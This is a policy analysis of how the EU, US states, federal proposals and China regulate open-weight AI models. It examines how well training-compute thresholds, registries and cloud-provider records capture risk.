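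Earlier versions of the California bill would have covered more companies. According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. These changes favour smaller open-weight developers, though the committee attributes them to opponents' concerns in general, not to a debate about open weights.

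Neither test depends on how a developer releases its model, so publishing the weights does not exempt a developer. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for purposes that include use, modification and copying. Uploading weights for anyone to download fits that definition, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the time it uploads them.

The California law requires the safety framework to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so a developer does not have to protect files it has deliberately published. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless that source is itself an AI model of this kind. A company therefore could not dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that another open model already gives it. This baseline is narrower than the one Kapoor and colleagues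 use for marginal risk.

### Federal policy and the August exemption

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which commissioned NTIA's study, also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration returned to testing models in 2026. The CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course, increasing oversight of AI* links the change to cyberattack risks from models such as Anthropic's Mythos. It describes testing agreements that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

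In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 4 August, officials previewed the resulting framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the framework exempted open-weight models but that officials were considering including them.

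Reports differ on how far the exemption extends. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says it covers open-weight models made by US companies. According to AskFuzz's headline, *US spares Chinese AI models from safety testing framework*, it also covers Chinese models. The difference has little practical effect, because a voluntary American programme cannot compel a Chinese company to submit a model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check the wording.

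Supporters of the exemption argue that open and closed models need different treatment. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the two differ in their lifecycles, security and relationships with the government, and that using the same checkpoint for both would add paperwork without equal protection. Open-weight models do have a different lifecycle, but that is a reason to test them earlier and more thoroughly, and the exemption provides for no testing.

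Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. The exemption also appears to leave out the models that most worry officials in Washington, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model for review.

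A separate voluntary accord includes Nvidia, an open-weight developer. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Because the commitment applies to companies, it could bring auditors into Nvidia even though its open-weight models are exempt from the August testing framework.

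### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The paper mentions no exemption or special duty for open weights in any of the bills.

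**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original bill with four colleagues in July. The LegiScan record *US HB9925* (2026) shows its referral to House committees on 23 July. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, it used the same 10^26 threshold as the states but a different financial test:

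- Every developer above 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report for each new frontier model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also pay for continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

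The spending test could cover open-weight companies that earn little from their models. A company with $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would face the middle tier of duties under this version, but would not be a large developer under California's law. The bill would also have covered foreign developers doing business with the United States, and had no separate provision for open weights.

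The July bill would have prevented states from imposing new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties for frontier models. Trahan has since dropped that approach. She released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the bill text to follow, according to the Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

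Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December. The bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the model's safety. If the bill treats open-weight models the same way as closed ones, the licensing decision would come while the developer can still withhold the weights.

The **SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For an open-weight developer,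 the cost of that liability would depend on whether it extends to copies other people have modified.

The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not begin for 18 months. The best closed models now lead open ones by less time than that, so even if the act passed quickly, at least one generation of open-weight models would fall outside most of the rules.

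### China regulates the service

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by seven Chinese agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the government. The measures set no compute threshold.

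Companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China fall outside the measures. DeepSeek's chatbot is clearly a public service, but it is less clear whether weights that users download and run themselves count as one. A Chinese open-weight developer therefore faces legal pressure mainly through the service it runs alongside the weights, and it will usually want the same model to be suitable for both the service and the open release.

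Technical standards can also affect which open models businesses choose. In a February 2024 document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies building a public service on someone else's foundation model to use one that its developer had filed with the authorities. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in November 2025 and covers the security of training data, models and services. A separate voluntary framework, which the committee updated in September 2025, discusses the risks of open-source models, such as defects passing from a base model into products built on it.

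### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Main duty | Treatment of open weights | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | About 10^23 FLOP and broad abilities | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Qualifying open-source models exempt from documentation duties | In force; fines since August 2026 |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No exemption | In force; fines since August 2026 |
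| California | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency reports; safety framework for large developers | No exemption; framework covers security of unreleased weights only | In force |
| New York | Same two tests | Safety framework and incident reports for large developers | Triggers do not depend on release method | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same two tests | Similar duties, plus audits for large developers from 2028 | Triggers do not depend on release method | Starts 1 January 2027 |
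| US testing framework | Classified benchmark | Voluntary government review | Exempt, according to August reports | In operation; text unpublished as of September |
| US accord | Signature by the company | Internal safety team and outside auditor | No reported exemption | Voluntary; deadline 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations in the July version, with financial tiers | Transparency, audits, outside assessment | No separate provision in the July version | Revised summary published |
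| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | No reported exemption | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government testing and safety standards | No reported exemption | Discussion draft |
| China | Generative AI service for the public | Security assessment and filing for influential services | Publishing weights alone not clearly covered | In force |

### Which developers the thresholds catch

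Several open-weight developers have published enough information to estimate their models' pre-training compute with the architecture formula. The estimates below leave out later training and private synthetic data. Some of the models are old, and their successors may have taken much more compute to train.

| Developer and model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
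| DeepSeek, V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Z.AI, GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |

All five models are far above 10^23 FLOP, so the EU would treat them as general-purpose. Only Nvidia's clearly exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Because it is dense, it exceeds that threshold with far less training data than the others. Nvidia released it in June 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. V4-Pro is too close to the threshold to classify from these figures. The other three are below it unless later training or synthetic data added a lot of compute. GLM-5 would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP more to reach it.

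Kimi K2.5 also shows how training compute accumulates across updates. Moonshot trained the original K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued training on about 15 trillion more to produce K2.5, roughly doubling the total compute. Two more rounds of the same size would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would no longer qualify for the EU exemption.

Mistral has disclosed that its December 2025 model, Mistral Large 3, has 41 billion active parameters, but not how many tokens it was trained on. Its training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP at about 41 trillion tokens, only moderately more than Alibaba used for Qwen3.

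All five models in the table appear to fall below the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest count, Nvidia's, is less than a fifth of that. A model with as many active parameters as V4-Pro would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, ten times what DeepSeek used. Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia all earn far more than $500 million a year, so they would face the heavier duties as soon as one of their models passed the threshold, but not before.

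The federal accord covers Nvidia, because Nvidia signed it, but not Amazon, Mistral or the four Chinese developers. China's measures cover Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI when they offer AI services to the Chinese public. The measures don't cover anyone who downloads these developers' weights outside China and runs them privately.

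## How well training compute indicates risk

A developer can estimate before training how much compute a model will take, but not how dangerous it will be. Compute thresholds therefore assume that more compute produces a more capable model and that a more capable model can do more harm. The first assumption holds fairly well for models released around the same time, but much less well over several years, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

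### The case for a first filter

The main evidence for the first assumption comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves in a regular way as developers add compute, data and parameters. Compute predicts particular abilities less reliably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) says that performance rises with compute but occasionally leaps in surprising ways. A developer may know that its next model will be better without knowing what it will be able to do.

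Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds several practical reasons for using compute. Developers can easily calculate it from figures they already have before training starts, in time to plan security and testing. They can't reduce it much without weakening the model, at least with a given design and algorithm. A cloud company can check the total without seeing the model or its data.

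Training cost also rises with compute, so a high compute threshold spares small developers. Heim assumes a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which he calls optimistic. At that price and 50% utilisation, the final training run alone costs about $100,000 at 10^23 FLOP, $10 million at 10^25 and $100 million at 10^26. Few universities or start-ups can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Neither work treats a high count as proof of danger. Pistillo and colleagues call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and say it should come with a way to update it. Regulators would use it to decide which developers must report and test their models, and the tests would show whether a model is dangerous. On this view, a false alarm leads a developer to do some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, particularly for open weights, because people may download the model before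 anyone examines it.

The second assumption, that capability indicates risk, fails for some specialised models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, President Biden's 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold at 10^23 operations instead of 10^26. When Heim wrote in April 2024, one model appeared to exceed the lower threshold, and no publicly known model exceeded the higher one.

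### Compute and test scores

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates training compute where it can. Among models released in 2023, those trained with more compute generally score higher. Alibaba's Qwen-7B, trained with 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, scores 106. Meta's Llama 2-70B, with 8.1 × 10^23, scores 113, and OpenAI's GPT-4, with 2.1 × 10^25, scores 126. But Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scores 4 points higher than Llama 2-70B, even though it was trained with three quarters as much compute.

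The pattern breaks down when the comparison covers several years:

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
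| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

All four closed models are above the EU's 10^25 threshold, and all three open ones are below it. Yet DeepSeek-V3 outscores GPT-4, and the updated R1 matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released three months earlier, while using about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 matches Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, Grok 4 would have used more than eight times as much compute as K2.5.

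The margins of error on these scores are wide, spanning about ten points for K2.5 and Grok 4, so small differences between models mean little. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, after publishing these scores. The index measures general ability, and a model with a high score may be poor at the tasks that worry regulators most.

### How far open models trail closed ones

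Epoch AI also estimates how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

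Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. It also notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

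In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of 4 to 7 months between leading open-weight and closed models in the hacking skills that worry many governments, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 4 months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released almost 7 months earlier. AISI is less confident in the second result because it used fewer simulations. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months, using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

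Most of these estimates lie between four and ten months. They are awkward for compute thresholds because open developers appear to use much less compute than closed ones. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert finds it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead, given the differences in compute for training and research. He also considers closed models more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores, so the scores may understate the benefits of the extra compute.

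If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a regulator can't assume that an open model will need close to that much compute to acquire it.

### The falling cost of a given score

Running a model at a given level of ability is also becoming much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average decline at 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year.

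Estimates of how fast prices fall depend heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly halved each year. Measured per completed task, the price to the buyer stopped falling, because "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps and process far more text for each answer.

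Both rates measure the price of using finished models, which also depends on competition and hardware, so neither applies directly to training compute. Lowering a training threshold thirteenfold every year based on these figures would be a mistake. But the falling price affects how many people can use a powerful open model once it is released. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

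### Why the same compute goes further

**Better training methods** explain part of the change. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher with 6.4 times less compute, a reduction of about 2.8 times a year. One improvement was V3's mixture-of-experts design. The rate is rough because it comes from one pair of models made by different companies, and V3 also benefited from distillation.

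Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ considerably in ability, because developers don't always use compute to make a model as capable as possible. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that recent models had about 20 times more training data per parameter than the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws recommended. The additional training improves a small model that is cheap to run, but the developer could have used the same compute to train a larger, more capable one.

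**Distillation** uses a larger model to train a smaller one with much less compute than training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving of up to tenfold. A tenfold saving would bring a model that needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch below the EU threshold. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the smaller model is likely to inherit risks from the larger one despite using less training compute.

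On one reading, the Commission's guidelines treat a distilled model as part of the original when the same developer makes both. A company then couldn't avoid its duties by distilling its own systemic-risk model. A different company could still distil that model and stay below the compute threshold.

**Reinforcement learning after pre-training** can add a lot of ability for little compute. DeepSeek used it to build R1 from V3 and improve its reasoning. The updated R1 scores 9 points higher than V3 with about 21% more compute, while Llama 2-70B scores 8 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter version but took five times the compute. Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all 9 points, since DeepSeek made other changes and R1 also does more computation for each answer.

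**More computation when the model is used** can make up for less training. The model can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer than the usual optimum can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

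Using more computation per answer is expensive at scale but cheap for a few valuable tasks. If an answer normally costs a tenth of a cent, using 1,000 times more computation raises the price to a dollar. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Users of open-weight models decide how much computation to use on each answer, and the developer's count of training compute doesn't include it.

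### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a constant factor g every year. If the ability takes C₀ today, then after t years it takes:

C = C₀ / g^t

If g = 3, close to the rate from the comparison of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. After 4.2 years it reaches 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts treating a model as general-purpose. If g = 2, a tenfold fall takes 3.3 years.

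The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026. By the architecture formula, a developer could use that much compute by training a model with 13 billion active parameters on about 8 trillion tokens, half the number Arcee used for Trinity Large. At Heim's chip price, the training would cost about $650,000 instead of $10 million.

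The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act. Whether it should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. The Commission would have to lower it as methods improve to keep catching models with a given dangerous ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon. More small developers would then have to comply, which would undo one of the main advantages of using compute. The Commission would have to raise the threshold as the leading companies train with more compute if it wanted to catch only models near the frontier. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Heim says that the need to adjust thresholds for better algorithms is "not immediately obvious", though he adds that compute thresholds are fairly easy to adjust.

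### Criticism and alternative triggers

Researchers made most of these objections before the recent open models appeared. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Sara Hooker's 2024 argument that thresholds miss many large improvements that add nothing to training FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and not always upward, and that much depends on how people use the model. The table above supports the first of these claims.

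Meyers and colleagues add that a simple measure changes what people work on. Companies and officials spend their time establishing whether a model is above the threshold, and perhaps finding ways to stay below it, when they could be examining the model itself. They recommend that the EU's AI Office reconsider its reliance on compute. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to their project, though the authors say that the views are their own.)

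Ansari goes further and rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier. He still considers thresholds useful for an initial selection of models, provided that other rules cover what happens after training. This is close to the proposals of Heim and of Pistillo and colleagues. Critics and defenders mainly disagree about how many dangerous models thresholds can miss and still be worth having, but those cited here don't give a number.

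Regulators could add capability tests by requiring developers to test any model that exceeds a compute threshold or reaches a set score on an agreed benchmark. This would cover an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5 if the score were set at the level of older models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But a full test is possible only once the model exists, so regulators would still need to track compute for early warning. Developers can also tune models to a benchmark, and a test loses its value when most models do well on it.

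In Zhu's study, leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the measured annual price decline by 0.49 log points because it altered the gaps between the models' scores. A legal threshold set at a particular score could have the same problem, since the choice of tests might determine which models are above it even if it doesn't change their ranking.

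Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another trigger. They argue that risk grows with the number of people exposed, and that the number of users is easier to measure and harder to manipulate than the number of operations. Like the AI Act's test of registered business users, this suits closed services better than open weights. The nearest equivalent for open weights is the number of downloads, but that count includes repeated and automated downloads, omits copies that people pass on, and starts only after release. A capable group planning an attack may also need only one download, even if few other people use the model.

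Regulators could also select companies instead of models, for example by their revenue or total spending on AI. The American state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act combine such tests with a compute threshold. A rule based only on company tests would cover everything a large developer makes, including small distilled models with low compute counts. It would easily cover Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It would be less likely to cover a company that produces a strong open-weight model on a modest budget. For open-weight models, a combination seems most useful, with compute used for early warning, capability tests required before release whatever the compute count, and company size used to decide how much paperwork to require.

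### How many models are above the thresholds

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's database and none known to be above 10^26. Epoch AI's later estimates put Grok 4 well above 10^26 and add several models above 10^25, including GPT-5 and Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max. It is hard to count these models reliably for 2026 because many developers no longer publish the necessary figures. Epoch AI's May 2026 data gives no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which score above GPT-5.

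The number of open-weight models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, will probably rise soon. DeepSeek's largest model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train in December 2024 and 9.7 × 10^24 in April 2026, a growth rate of about 2.2 times a year. If that continues, DeepSeek's next large model will clearly exceed the threshold, and the company will reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2029. This projection is based on two models, and a chip shortage or a better training method could easily change it.

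*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called on the Commission to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that the lower threshold covers less capable models than legislators intended. The paper described compute as an imperfect but acceptable measure for now. It recommended capability tests in the long run, but only as an optional alternative to compute until they are more reliable.

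Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the burden on developers of older and weaker models. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4. Among the open-weight models with enough published data to estimate their compute, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B would fall below the threshold and V4-Pro would no longer be borderline. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but it would first have to identify them without a compute report.

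## Reports from developers and records from cloud providers

A regulator can learn about a large training run from the developer or from the cloud provider that rents out the chips. The developer knows far more but has more to gain from understating the figures. The EU already requires developers to report large training runs. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed one reporting duty for developers and another for cloud companies, but finalised neither. Since then, American policy has focused much more on which foreign companies may use American chips than on what anyone trains with them.

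### The American reporting proposal

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed quarterly reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), applied to any US company or resident that was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

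- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a cluster with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

Reaching the cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Arcee's cluster for Trinity Large was far below the threshold.

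Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a list of the activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that stopped these activities would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The questions had to cover training plans, security during training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of adversarial testing. The list did not include publication of the weights, but it was only a minimum, so BIS could have asked about that too. The definition of a covered model was better suited to open-weight models because it included models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer supplied them with safeguards.

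The six-month outlook would have been especially useful for open-weight models, because BIS could have asked about release plans before training began. California's transparency report isn't due until the developer deploys the model.

BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. BIS promised to keep their answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires.

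The proposal was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. BIS's legal power to demand answers came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore had to present its questions about AI models as a survey of the defence industrial base. A later president could try to use the Act in the same way, but a reporting duty passed by Congress would be harder to revoke and would not have to be justified as a defence survey.

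### What the EU learns

The EU requires notice at a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 FLOP. The developer sends the Commission its own estimate, and the cluster's owner files no matching report. Below the threshold, an exempt open-source developer does not have to send the Commission a notice or technical documentation. If the total compute for DeepSeek's V4-Pro was just under the threshold, the Commission may not have learned of the model until its public release.

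### Model registries

A registry would give the government a standing list of models instead of a series of notices. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose national registries for frontier models, comparable to those for medicines, chemicals and dangerous pathogens. Developers would register a model before deploying it to the public and check the entry twice a year. An entry would include:

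- the developer and the model's functions;
- whether the model is open source;
- its size and a general description of its architecture;
- the compute used in training, retraining and post-training;
- the amount, type and origin of the training data;
- the hardware used and the security measures protecting the model;
- the methods and results of the developer's evaluations;
- how the developer monitors the model after deployment.

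The registry would be confidential. Developers would report what they already know and would not need a government licence for the model. McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing registration mainly by requiring businesses and other third parties to use only registered models, with fines based on a developer's turnover as a second measure.

The duty on users could help with open-weight models even when the developer is abroad and ignores the fine, because a bank or hospital that downloads the model could still check the registry. A criminal would not check, so the duty would encourage developers to register but would not prevent misuse.

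The open-source field is useful only if developers fill it in before they publish the weights. Otherwise, a developer could register a model as closed, publish its weights a month later and correct the entry at the next six-monthly check, long after the files had spread. Requiring developers to state whether they intend to publish the weights, and to update the entry before uploading them, would fix this.

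The proposal also sets its threshold above the models of September 2024, so that it covers only the next generation. If regulators had set that threshold at GPT-4's training compute, it would have excluded V4-Pro, which used less than half as much in pre-training.

### The know-your-customer proposal

Cloud companies could report their customers' large training runs, even when the customers do not. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. Verified US customers would be exempt.

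Providers would also have to report, within 15 days, any transaction by a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The department would set the technical criteria for such models separately. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates of training, the type of chip and the arrangements for protecting the weights. If a project that began below the criteria met them during training, the provider would have to report it then. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would report through the US provider.

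Researchers had already proposed similar checks. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim argued in a 2023 paper that the United States should require them for advanced AI development. Ansari also summarises a 2024 paper in which Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing the rules, for example by cutting off a customer. The Commerce proposal relied mostly on record-keeping.

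AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The training reports were based on Biden's revoked order, but the identity checks were also based on an order from January 2021, so the department could revive the checks without the reports.

### What a provider can see

Cloud customers install their own software, so the provider mostly sees how they use its machines. Its ordinary records help to answer some questions:

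| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Who is paying | Who will use the chips, if the customer is a reseller |
| Chips and hours | The most computing the customer could have done | How much of it the chips actually did |
| Traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | What the job is |
| Power use | Whether the chips are busy | Whether they are training a model or running one |

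Training a model usually keeps many chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with constant traffic between them. When a model is running for users, the load tends to rise and fall with demand. A cloud provider can often use these patterns to make a good guess about whether a customer is training a model, but generating a large body of synthetic data or running a scientific simulation can also keep many chips busy for weeks.

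A cloud provider doesn't normally see the training data or know what the model is for. It also can't tell whether the developer will publish the weights, because the training computation is the same either way. A regulator would have to get this information from the developer.

### What a bill proves

The hardware formula can be rearranged to give the number of chips a run needs:

N = C / (L · H · U)

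For a run of 10^25 FLOP lasting 90 days (7.776 million seconds) on H100s at 40% utilisation:

10^25 / (7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3,250 chips

A training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 3,250 H100 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,500. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the smaller run uses up to about 2.3 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. That would be hard to spot in the total electricity use of a 100-megawatt data centre.

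The bill for the smaller run would show 7.0 million chip-hours. The chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. The bill doesn't show utilisation, so the actual training compute could be anything up to that maximum. At 40% utilisation, it would be 10^25 FLOP, or 5 × 10^24 if the customer used half the chip-hours to answer users' questions. The maximum also depends on the number format, and 8-bit arithmetic would double it to about 5 × 10^25.

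To catch every run above 10^25 FLOP from bills alone, a regulator would have to question every customer that used more than 1.4 million H100-hours, allowing for 8-bit arithmetic. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, that many hours yields about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the threshold, so most of the customers questioned might be well below it.

A low cloud bill also doesn't show that a model took little compute to train, because the customer may have used its own chips, rented from other providers or built on weights that someone else trained.

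Cloud bills are more useful for checking a developer's report than for replacing it. If a developer reports 10^25 FLOP and paid for 7.0 million chip-hours, the implied utilisation is 40%, which is plausible. If it reported 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the same hours, utilisation would be only 12%, and the regulator should ask what else the chips were used for. Failed experiments could explain the gap.

### Rules on remote access to chips

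US export controls have long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count renting out the same chips as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to such chips. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued for a Senate version on the grounds that foreign adversaries could train models on chips under US jurisdiction and BIS had no power to require a licence.

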